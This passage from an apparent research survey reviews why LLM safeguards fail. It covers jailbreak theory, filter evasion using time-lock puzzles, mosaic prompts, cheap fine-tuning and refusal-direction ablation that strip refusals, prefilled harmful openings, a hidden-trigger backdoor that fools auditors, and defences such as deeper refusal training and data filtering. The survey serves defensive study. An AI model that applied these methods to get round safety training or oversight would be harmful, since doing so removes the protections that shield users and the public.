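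The experiment shows that a few sentences in the right voice can change Llama 2's tone and opinions. Getting it to explain how to make a weapon could be much harder, because the model would also need to have learned the answer, and developers train hardest against such requests.

One can write any distribution over text as a sum of two others, so the mixture alone assumes very little. The deeper problem is that the theory also assumes that the bad component stays bad whatever it reads, and that each of its sentences keeps adding evidence against the good component. Together, these strong assumptions make a user's message evidence about what sort of writer the model should imitate. But a chat model receives markers that separate the user's words from its own, and training could teach it to treat a hostile message as a reason to refuse. Such training would change how the model reacts to prompts,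 not just reduce $\alpha$.

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested whether this happens. They fine-tuned small models to suppress a behaviour, then tried to bring it back by putting examples of it in the prompt. They also studied instruction-tuned models in real use. In all cases, a formula derived from Bayes's rule predicted when the suppressed behaviour would return. This supports the mixture as a description of how models respond to many examples. It is weaker evidence that the mixture's components exist, because in the tests on GPT-2 models the formula was about as accurate as existing formulas that don't assume them.

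The mixture also doesn't obviously explain every known jailbreak. The gibberish strings that Zou and colleagues found don't look like the work of a malicious writer, and neither do harmful requests written in a computer encoding.

Other researchers have looked for proofs that don't need the mixture. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) examines when a network is surjective, meaning that every possible output is produced by some input. A network is surjective if all its layers are, so the paper analyses the common types of layer one at a time. Whether a layer is surjective can depend on its parameters. For example, an attention layer whose value weights are all zero outputs only zeros. Surjectivity guarantees only that an input exists for each output. An attacker still has to find that input, and it may be a list of internal numbers that no typed text produces.

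### Recognizing forbidden content

A developer who can't rely on training might instead check the text going into and out of the model. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that such checks also have limits. They distinguish rules about patterns, such as a list of banned words, from rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for crimes. Safety fine-tuning is mostly meant to enforce rules about meaning, so arguments against such rules affect it too.

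One argument concerns programs, which users often ask models to write. Whether a program is harmful depends on what it does when it runs. Rice's theorem, a classical result about computation, establishes that no algorithm can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. No checker can therefore sort every program correctly into permitted and forbidden.

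Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because it concerns idealized machines with unlimited memory. They answer that malware detection has remained hard on real computers. More importantly, the theorem only rules out a checker that is right in every case. A checker could still accept only the programs it can verify, though it would reject some harmless ones. Anderson's reference monitor doesn't need to check the program, because it controls which files the program can reach.

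*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) derives limits on AI security from a related result, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Such a limit also permits a defence that rejects whatever it can't verify, if the operator can accept the lost usefulness.

Glukhov and colleagues also give an argument that holds for texts of limited length. Suppose a model can scramble its answer on request in a way the user can undo. A checker that sees only the scrambled answer can't distinguish a harmless text from a forbidden one scrambled to look harmless, so if it has to be certain, it must allow everything or nothing.

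This result does not cover a checker that reads the user's instructions together with the answer, a limitation stated in the paper. It also requires a model that can carry out complicated transformations accurately, which 2023 models often could not do without a tool for running code. Models have since become much better at this, so the second limitation now offers less protection.

### Assembling a forbidden result from permitted pieces

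Even a model that correctly judged every message could still help someone do harm. Glukhov and colleagues describe a "mosaic prompt", in which the user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and then combines them. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key, but many of its individual functions also appear in ordinary software. A model that refused to write any of them would be of little use to programmers. Code with both defensive and criminal uses raises the same difficulty. Isaac Asimov had described a similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, in which several robots together poison someone by each carrying out a step that seems innocent.

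Unlike the other arguments here, this one does not depend on a flaw in the training. The model ought to answer each request, and it has no access to the conversations in which the user made the others. Refusing harmful requests is therefore a different goal from preventing harmful results. The difference matters less for a trust boundary that only has to decide whether a user may read a certain file, because that check concerns a single action.

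In an extreme version, the checker permits only two answers. The user treats one as a 0 and the other as a 1, and has the model reveal a forbidden text one bit per conversation. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character text takes 8,000 conversations. This proves that information can leak even when only two answers are allowed, but anyone monitoring the account would have plenty of time to notice the attack.

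Ordinary mosaic prompts have a different limitation. The user must know how the pieces fit together, and someone who knows that much may not need the model. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) reduces this obstacle by using another language model to break a forbidden question into smaller ones and combine the target's answers. The attacker still needs a helper model that won't refuse and is capable enough to do this. The paper also defines a limit on how much forbidden information a system's answers may leak, designs a mechanism that meets it by adding randomness, and derives a trade-off between that protection and the usefulness of the answers.

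Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as a security problem, not just a machine learning one. They suggest access controls that separate trusted users and sources from untrusted ones, supplemented by content checks. Their argument supports this most clearly for models connected to tools, where an operator can list the permitted actions. It is harder to apply to a public chatbot, whose harmful output may be only information.

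### Filters weaker than the model

Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that a safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a version of this for filters that read a prompt before the model does. Companies normally make such filters much smaller than the model to keep them fast and cheap. The proof shows that an attacker can use this difference in computing power to hide a harmful prompt from the filter.

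It uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that is quick to make but slow to solve. In the standard design, the maker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get $n$ and picks a starting number $r$. The solution is

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

the remainder on dividing $r^{2^t}$ by $n$. A solver has to square $r$ again and again, $t$ times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The maker has a shortcut. Take $n=77$, $r=2$ and $t=10$. A solver who starts from 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder each time, arrives at 16. The maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can therefore replace the exponent $2^{10}=1024$ by its remainder on division by 6 × 10, which is 4. Since $2^4=16$, the maker gets the solution almost immediately. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody is known to be able to recover the shortcut from $n$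 on an ordinary computer.

In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle and makes the result look like random digits. Language models use random digits to choose their words, so the attacker generates an innocent-looking prompt using these digits instead. The target model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. Rejecting unreadable text would stop an ordinary encoded request, but it doesn't stop this one because the prompt reads normally.

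The theorem establishes that there are models for which no fast filter works. To prove this, Ball and colleagues built a model that searches its prompts for hidden puzzles. The obvious objection is that no developer trains a chatbot to do this. They admit that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but warn that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. In 2016, for example, someone stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that was once thought to be only theoretical. This case shows that the risk is real, but it doesn't show how often theoretical flaws cause damage.

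*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the version published at a machine-learning conference, gives a better answer. An outside party who cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works whatever is inside it, so a single bad case defeats the general method. The argument is convincing for a regulator dealing with a company's secret model, but less so for a company filtering a model it trained itself.

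Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) went further than the theorem, both in its title and in its claim that the result holds for any filter-based system. The theorem also depends on how much less computation the filter uses than the model. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the model a running time of $t$ and each filter $t^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were one half, a model that took a million steps would face a filter that took a thousand. The theorem does not cover a filter that does a tenth of the model's work. Ball and colleagues therefore go beyond their proof when they conclude that spending on safety "must match or exceed" spending on capability.

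They also proved a result about filters on the model's output, and this one holds even for filters with more computing power than the model. It concerns outputs whose harm appears only later, when someone acts on them. One of their examples is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They note that if the harm is easy to recognize in the text, an output filter is easy to build and the theorem does not apply.

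The 2026 version includes small experiments with 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2, a filter from Meta, let 34% through, and Google's ShieldGemma let 79% through. When the prompts were encoded, Llama Guard 2 let through between 66% and 88%, and ShieldGemma between 78% and 92%. These results show that small filters have trouble with text they can't decode, the weakness Wei and colleagues predicted. They do not test the theorem, because none of the encodings used had the theorem's guarantee that an encoded prompt is indistinguishable from an innocent one.

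A related attack, which also made the model decode a request before answering it, worked on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Quanta Magazine blamed separate filters that were too weak to read the hidden text, while Ball and colleagues blamed the safety mechanisms inside the models. Either way, their theorem does not justify relying on training alone, because it supports putting judgement inside the model but does not show that the model will judge well.

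Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, combined this argument with the observation that training only makes bad answers rarer. They put filters with limited budgets around a range of current models and measured how often harmful answers got through. The rate fell as the budgets grew, then levelled off above zero, which they interpret as the lowest rate such defences can reach.

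This is hard to accept because they used keywords to identify harmful answers, so a harmless answer that merely discusses an attack could keep the rate above zero however good the filter was. More careful measures have a similar problem. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated methods for judging whether a jailbreak had worked. Even the best method wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on one set of answers and 3.9% on another. A floor of a few per cent might therefore come from measurement error.

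### Worst cases and the cost of attack

The mixture argument is worrying because the developer has to make bad behaviour a thousand times rarer to force a fixed number of extra sentences on the attacker. Passwords favour the defender instead, since each random letter or digit the owner adds multiplies the number of possible guesses by 62. If real models work as the argument describes, better training will not make attacks difficult. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on prompt length could serve as a guardrail in theory, but they estimate that an attack needs only three sentences, so the limit would have to be very short. The attacker does not need to know $\alpha$ or $\beta$. They can lengthen the prompt, read the reply and try again, and they can fine-tune an open-weight model to supply text in the right voice. Only testing can show whether that text works equally well on a company's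 private model, and the same is true of the costs that testers measured in 2026.

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, no single setting of a model's parameters can exactly meet one requirement on harmful inputs and a different one on benign inputs. The proof treats the model as an analytic function, which is so smooth that its values in any small region determine its values everywhere connected to that region. Behaviour that exactly met the requirement for harmful inputs would therefore extend to benign ones. The theorem rules out only exact compliance and sets no minimum failure rate, because an analytic function can come arbitrarily close to one value in one region and a different value in another.

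Some proofs also favour the defender. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its certificate, a proven bound on the chance that an attack gets through, assumes that an attack always fails once enough of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes only that the attack then usually fails, and estimates how often from data. Such a certificate is useful against the fragile strings that automated searches produce. A harmful request in plain English usually keeps its meaning when a few letters change, so it does not satisfy the assumption and the certificate gives no protection against it.

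## 2023 to 2026: how easily safety training is removed, and how shallow it is inside the model

All of these proofs and certificates apply to attackers who can only send text to a model, but an attacker who can also train the model can get around its refusals more directly. In 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples they uploaded, without releasing the model's weights.

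### Ten examples for twenty cents

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues measured how this kind of access affects a model's refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat directly, then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that received a 5. The test requests did not overlap with the harmful training examples, so a higher rate means the model had become more compliant in general.

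| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that teach obedience, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

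The starting rates differ because the tests used different system prompts, and the third row gives the highest rate from several lengths of training.

Training on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20. The same attack on Llama 2 took five weight updates. The developers had used thousands or millions of examples to teach the models to refuse.

OpenAI screened the data that customers uploaded, but its checks did not flag the attacks. Qi and colleagues also ran the 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's general moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4, given a suitable rubric, flagged all 100, so a better screen could probably stop that attack. But GPT-4 flagged none of the ten obedience examples, because each was harmless when read alone, like the pieces of a mosaic prompt, and the damage appeared only after training.

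The last two rows involve no attacker. A company that fine-tuned a model on Alpaca to make it more useful would not notice that it had weakened the model's refusals unless it tested for that afterwards. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may partly forget its earlier training, or that training it to be helpful works against training it to refuse.

A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can mix examples of refusals into the customer's data. When the researchers added 100 of these to the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, which was still more than ten times the rate before fine-tuning.

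The researchers also showed how a test of the finished model, run by the company before the customer can use it, can fail. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a secret trigger was present. The model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of requests without the trigger and 63.3% of requests with it. It would have looked nearly normal to an auditor who did not know the trigger.

### Refusals in the first few words

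Qi and colleagues took the five updates as a sign that safety training makes only surface-level changes to a model. Two accounts from 2024 made this idea more precise. According to one, the changes are at the beginning of the model's answer.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the base models from which Meta and Google had made them. They took a harmful request $x$ and a harmful answer $y$ that another model had written. At each position $t$ in the answer, they showed both models the text so far and measured how much their predictions for the next token differed:

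$$D_t=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$, and KL is the same measure of distance used as a penalty in preference training. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, $D_t$ was high for the first few tokens and then much lower. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have. If safety training had changed the model's reaction to harmful text throughout, $D_t$ would have stayed high for the whole answer.

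They also tested the base models, which had no safety training. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the 330 requests. When they made its answers begin with a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. For Gemma's base model, it fell from 85.4% to as little as 1.0%. In ordinary writing, an apology for being unable to help usually leads into a refusal, and the base models had learned this in pretraining. Training can therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it to begin its answers with a refusal. Llama 2's chat model began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases.

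The usual training methods do little to prevent this shortcut. People who write example answers don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. Reinforcement learning scores only the chat model's own answers, and if these nearly always open with a refusal, they rarely contain harmful continuations for training to penalize.

An invented example shows why this is fragile. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. If training reduces the first factor to 0.1% and leaves the second at 95%, the model gives the harmful answer less than once in a thousand attempts, but an attacker who gets the opening in place some other way succeeds 95% of the time.

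Anyone who runs an open-weight model can control how its answers begin, and Anthropic offered customers a similar feature for Claude. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2's chat model produced harmful answers to 42.1% of the requests, and with 40 tokens it did so for 57.0%. The 2023 attacks that tried to make a model begin its answer by agreeing to the request exploited the same weakness indirectly.

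The account also helps explain why so little fine-tuning is enough to remove safety training. When a safety-trained model trains on harmful answers, it gives their first tokens the lowest probability, so those tokens produce the largest corrections to its weights. In a run with 100 harmful examples, Llama 2's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

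### Training the refusal deeper

The obvious remedy is to train on the missing cases. Qi and colleagues made 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through. They trained Llama 2's chat model on these alongside ordinary harmless conversations. The table gives the attack success rate before and after this training.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
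| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized strings, on the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized strings, on requests from Zou and colleagues | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, on the 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little usefulness. In a comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred its answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

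The new training helped most against supplied openings, the attack it most resembled. The training examples contained harmful openings of up to 100 tokens, so the model had trained on openings as long as any in this test. Optimized strings still worked on nearly one request in five. As with the perplexity filter, a fairer test of the training would involve attackers who knew about it.

Deliberate retraining also overcame deeper refusals, although it did less damage in several cases. For companies that sell fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues designed a separate method that limits how much training can change the model's predictions for the first few tokens. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with this method and 88.9% without it. The method also reduced the success rate of the secret-trigger attack from 90.9% to 10.9%. Customers could still teach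 the model most of what they wanted, though after training on school mathematics problems, Llama 2 solved 37.4% of them with the method and 41.7% without it. The method cannot stop someone who holds the weights, because that person decides how to train them.

Later work has pushed refusals deeper still. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training discourages each token of an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average across three models was 3.3 with standard preference training and 9.0 with staged training. The models trained in stages also resisted better when the opening of an unsafe answer was supplied for them. Shallowness is therefore a property of common training methods, and developers can reduce it.

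A model's internal states may contain more information about harm than its behaviour suggests. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined these states partway through harmful answers. The signal that the text was harmful grew clearer as the answer went on, but it was much easier to detect at the special markers that open the assistant's turn than in the words of the answer. A model can apparently contain this signal and still continue, because it has not been trained to stop when the signal appears.

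### A direction for refusal

The other account comes from researchers who looked inside models as the models processed requests. A model represents each token of text as a list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions in this space, so that moving a point in one direction makes the text seem more positive, for example, or more French.

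Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They averaged a model's activations over a set of harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

If $\hat r$ is this direction scaled to length one, the dot product $x\cdot\hat r$ is how much of that direction is in an activation $x$. Removing the direction means setting that amount to zero and leaving the rest of $x$ unchanged. In two dimensions with $\hat r=(1,0)$, for example, $(3,4)$ would become $(0,4)$.

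The researchers did this in 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The models originally refused nearly all of a set of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one version of Gemma declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

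Anyone with the weights can make the removal permanent by editing them. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this cost less than $5 of computing and, unlike the fine-tuning attacks, needed no examples of harmful answers. On 159 further requests, three edited Qwen models complied with 78% to 84%. The edited Llama 2 models complied with 4% to 23% with Meta's default system prompt, and with 61% to 80% without it. The second range is the relevant one here because anyone who can edit the weights can also omit the prompt.

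The edited models were otherwise about as capable as before. The edited Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 79.9% for the original, and 90.8% on school mathematics, compared with 91.2%. Scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. That test covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where a good answer can be similar to a refusal. Some of the loss may come from choosing the refusal direction imprecisely. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for refusal directions that disturb other behaviour as little as possible in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), and reduced the loss on this test by 40% on average.

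Arditi and colleagues also suggest how the gibberish strings of 2023 work. The idea that a model imitates a malicious writer does not explain these strings well. In a small Qwen model, harmful requests normally produced a strong signal along the refusal direction. Adding a random string to the end of the request did not change this, but adding an adversarial string reduced the signal to about the level of a harmless request. The parts of the network that normally produce the signal attended to the adversarial string instead of the request. The evidence comes from one adversarial string and one model, so other strings may work differently.

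### More than one direction

Later studies found that more than a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that control refusal independently, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They also found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. A cone here is the set of all directions made by mixing a few basic ones in positive amounts.

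Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a question is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models. It compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Gemma 2, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to 0. Yet adding any of the directions had almost the same effect, making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

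The experiments give little support to the hope that an attacker would have to find and disable many separate refusal mechanisms. When Joad and colleagues removed only the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, although the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed every kind. The original paper may have been wrong about how models represent refusal internally, but its conclusion that refusal is easy to remove has held up.

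*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes 2025 work that found separate directions for how harmful a request is and whether to refuse it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A detector that reads activations might therefore catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. This works only if someone runs the detector, and a person with their own copy of the model has no reason to.

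The two accounts may describe the same event, one in the model's activations and the other in its output. Joad and colleagues read the activations at the last position before the answer begins, which they treat as the point where the model selects a response, and the refusal then appears in the answer's first words. But training refusals to start later in the answer would not obviously protect a model from this edit, which removes the direction at every token.

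By 2026 the edited models had become ordinary research tools. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measured the downsides of safety training for users in different languages. As stand-ins for models without that training, it used versions of four models with the refusal direction removed, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters.

### One prompt and fifteen models

Later attacks needed even less data. Microsoft (2026) described an experiment with a reinforcement-learning method that developers commonly use to improve a model's behaviour. The researchers instead used it to reward direct and detailed compliance. They trained each model on a single request for disinformation, without a sample answer. The request was fairly mild and mentioned no violence or crime. According to Microsoft, this undid the safety training of all 15 language models tested, which came from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek,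 Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families.

The effect spread well beyond disinformation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b became more willing to help in every category of a standard set of harmful requests, most of which were unrelated to the training prompt. This fits the evidence for a shared mechanism of refusal, since changing that mechanism would affect every topic. The technical paper, *GRP-Obliteration* (2026), points out that jailbreaks usually take repeated effort. A retrained model answers plainly worded harmful requests from then on.

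Microsoft published no success rates in its account, so "enough to undo" could describe a range of outcomes. The largest model had about 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. The company also said it was not calling current safety training ineffective, because the training meaningfully reduces harmful output in many deployments. Safety training can be useful even if it can be undone, since most people who deploy a model are not trying to retrain it for harm.

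*Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, from the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, reports that fine-tuning is a more effective attack when the training data includes a jailbreak. After such training, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 all had harmfulness scores close to 100%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were available only through their developers' services, so the companies' checks on fine-tuning had still not fixed the weakness that researchers reported in 2023.

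FAR.AI also tried to measure how much safety training holds back. It defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* estimates effective dangerous capability by multiplying two numbers, the model's accuracy $A$ on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and the share $C$ of dangerous requests with which it complies. With primes for the model after the attack, the gap is

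$$A'C'-AC.$$

In a hypothetical example, a small model answers 40% of the questions correctly and a large one 70%. An attack raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both without affecting accuracy. The gap is then 0.36 for the small model and 0.63 for the large one. The attack raised compliance equally in both, so the difference comes entirely from the large model's higher accuracy.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. It found that removing safeguards substantially increased dangerous capability, and that the increase was greater in larger models. Multiple-choice questions are a weak proxy for the ability to help someone build a weapon, which also takes planning, materials and practical skill. The direction of the trend is still plausible, and it means that removable safeguards become a bigger problem as models improve,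 even if removing them gets no easier.

### Measuring safety after fine-tuning

The claim that harmless fine-tuning damages safety has proved less certain than the results on deliberate attacks. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on five ordinary datasets, with four settings for each pairing of model and dataset. They tested the models on 1,840 harmful requests after each of five passes through the data.

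Safety generally got worse in the first two passes and then improved. By the last pass, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as when they started, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had become safer, and only the smallest Llama model was less safe on average. The last version was usually also the best at its task, so a company would deploy that one. The 2023 study trained on Alpaca and Dolly for a single pass, so it may have measured safety near its lowest point.

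Some of the apparent harm from fine-tuning was measurement error. Models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions started to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for dangerous information. Llama Guard 3, the Meta filter used as the judge, classed many of these answers as unsafe, even though a single letter can't help anyone do harm. The choice of test questions and judge could also change the conclusion about whether fine-tuning had made a model less safe. Two well-known defences had been tested with different questions and different judges, so their published results don't show which is better.

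People who want to remove safety training can still do so despite these problems. An attacker can stop at whichever pass suits them and discard any model that produces nonsense. Judging errors are also unlikely to explain a rise from 1.8% to 88.8%, and the models that Arditi and colleagues edited kept their scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The findings matter most to companies with no bad intentions, which should test the version they plan to deploy and check that it still gives sensible answers.

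### Safeguards for models that anyone can retrain

For open-weight models, the evidence counts heavily against safety fine-tuning as a boundary. It fails Anderson's requirement that it be tamper-proof, because anyone who has the weights can alter it for a few dollars. After release, the developer also loses most other means of control. It can't monitor how people use their copies, suspend their accounts, or make them run a filter, and later patches reach only the people who choose to install them.

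When OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, it assumed in its risk assessment that users would train the safeguards away. Microsoft's result for gpt-oss-20b later supported this assumption. If users will remove the safeguards, the model's refusal rate is little evidence of whether it is safe to release. The developer has to ask how much harm someone could do with the model after removing its refusals, and whether they could do as much with models that are already available. The answer also depends on how hard the testers tried, since an attacker with better methods might get more out of the same weights.

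If that answer is too worrying, the developer can try to build a safeguard that survives retraining. One approach is tamper-resistant training. The developer simulates the attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the original weights so that the attack achieves less. In a simplified form, training chooses the weights $\theta$ that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\big]-\lambda\,L_{\text{useful}}(\theta),$$

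where $a(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack $a$, and each $L$ is a loss, meaning a measure of how badly the model does at a task. The first term rewards weights that still do badly at harmful tasks after the attack. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the model good at everything else. Qi and colleagues noted in 2023 that a related method had made smaller models harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes, and suggested trying it on large ones.

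The weakness of this approach is that the average in the formula covers only the attacks in the set $\mathcal{A}$, just as ordinary safety training covers only the prompts in its training collection. The developer has to simulate an attack many times during training, which favours short attacks that need little compute. A real attacker needs to succeed only once, and can use more data, train for longer or choose a method outside the set. The knowledge also remains in the weights, so the defence has to block every retraining method that anyone later invents.

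The alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) proposes filtering pretraining data as a tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight models. A model that was never trained on a dangerous subject has no suppressed answers for an attacker to recover. Removing its refusal direction would make it answer, but the answers would be poor. To improve them, the attacker would have to find the missing material and train the model on it, which takes far more than ten examples of compliance. As with mosaic prompts, an attacker who can do that may not need the model.

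Filtering also has gaps. A user can supply what pretraining left out by putting the right documents in the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine. The filter may miss some passages, and a capable model may work out some of the removed information from the ordinary science that remains. Qi and colleagues similarly wrote in 2023 that careful selection of data could reduce the scope and severity of harmful behaviour but could not completely prevent it. The developer also has to decide what to exclude before an expensive training run, and can't apply the method to a model that people have already downloaded.

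Filtering works much better against some harms than others. Detailed knowledge of how to make a biological weapon is specialized, and few users would miss it. Fraud, harassment and disinformation need little beyond fluent writing and a general understanding of people, which no developer could remove from a useful chatbot. Computer intrusion is a harder case, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering also does not address prompt injection, which need not involve dangerous knowledge.

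Developers can combine the two methods, filtering out a few specialized subjects and using tamper-resistant training to make the rest harder to recover. There is also a political dispute over whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used one of them, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article replies that attackers adapt faster than the institutions they target, since a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. The article adds that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models reportedly does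 not cover open ones.

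## 2024 to 2026: patching known jailbreaks against attackers who adapt

A company that runs a model on its own servers can update it for every user at any time. Companies use these updates to patch jailbreaks as they learn of them, and Anthropic did this for Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The patches of 2023 stopped individual prompts but not the methods that produced them. Since then, developers have trained on far more examples of each attack, run automated attacks during training, and changed how models process harmful text internally. Most of these defences did very well in their first tests but much worse once people designed attacks to defeat them.

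### The patching cycle

A typical patch takes four steps:

1. Someone finds an attack. The company's own red team may discover it, a researcher may report it, or it may turn up in records of suspicious conversations.
2. The developer generates variants. A model trained on a single prompt might learn to refuse only that wording, so the developer has another language model rewrite the attack many times, with different harmful requests inside it.
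3. The developer retrains the model to refuse the variants, along with harmless requests of a similar form that it should still answer. Some developers retrain a classifier that screens prompts instead, which is quicker and leaves the model as it was.
4. The developer tries the old attack again. If it fails and ordinary requests still work, the new version goes out.

The last step can provide good evidence about the old attack. If the developer tries $n$ new variants that the model didn't see in training and all of them fail, the developer can be 95% confident that the success rate for such variants is below the $p$ for which $(1-p)^n=0.05$, which is roughly $3/n$. After 300 failed attempts, the limit is about 1%. But this limit applies only to variants produced in the same way. Attackers have strong reason to try other methods once the old prompt stops working, and the test doesn't measure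 how often those would succeed.

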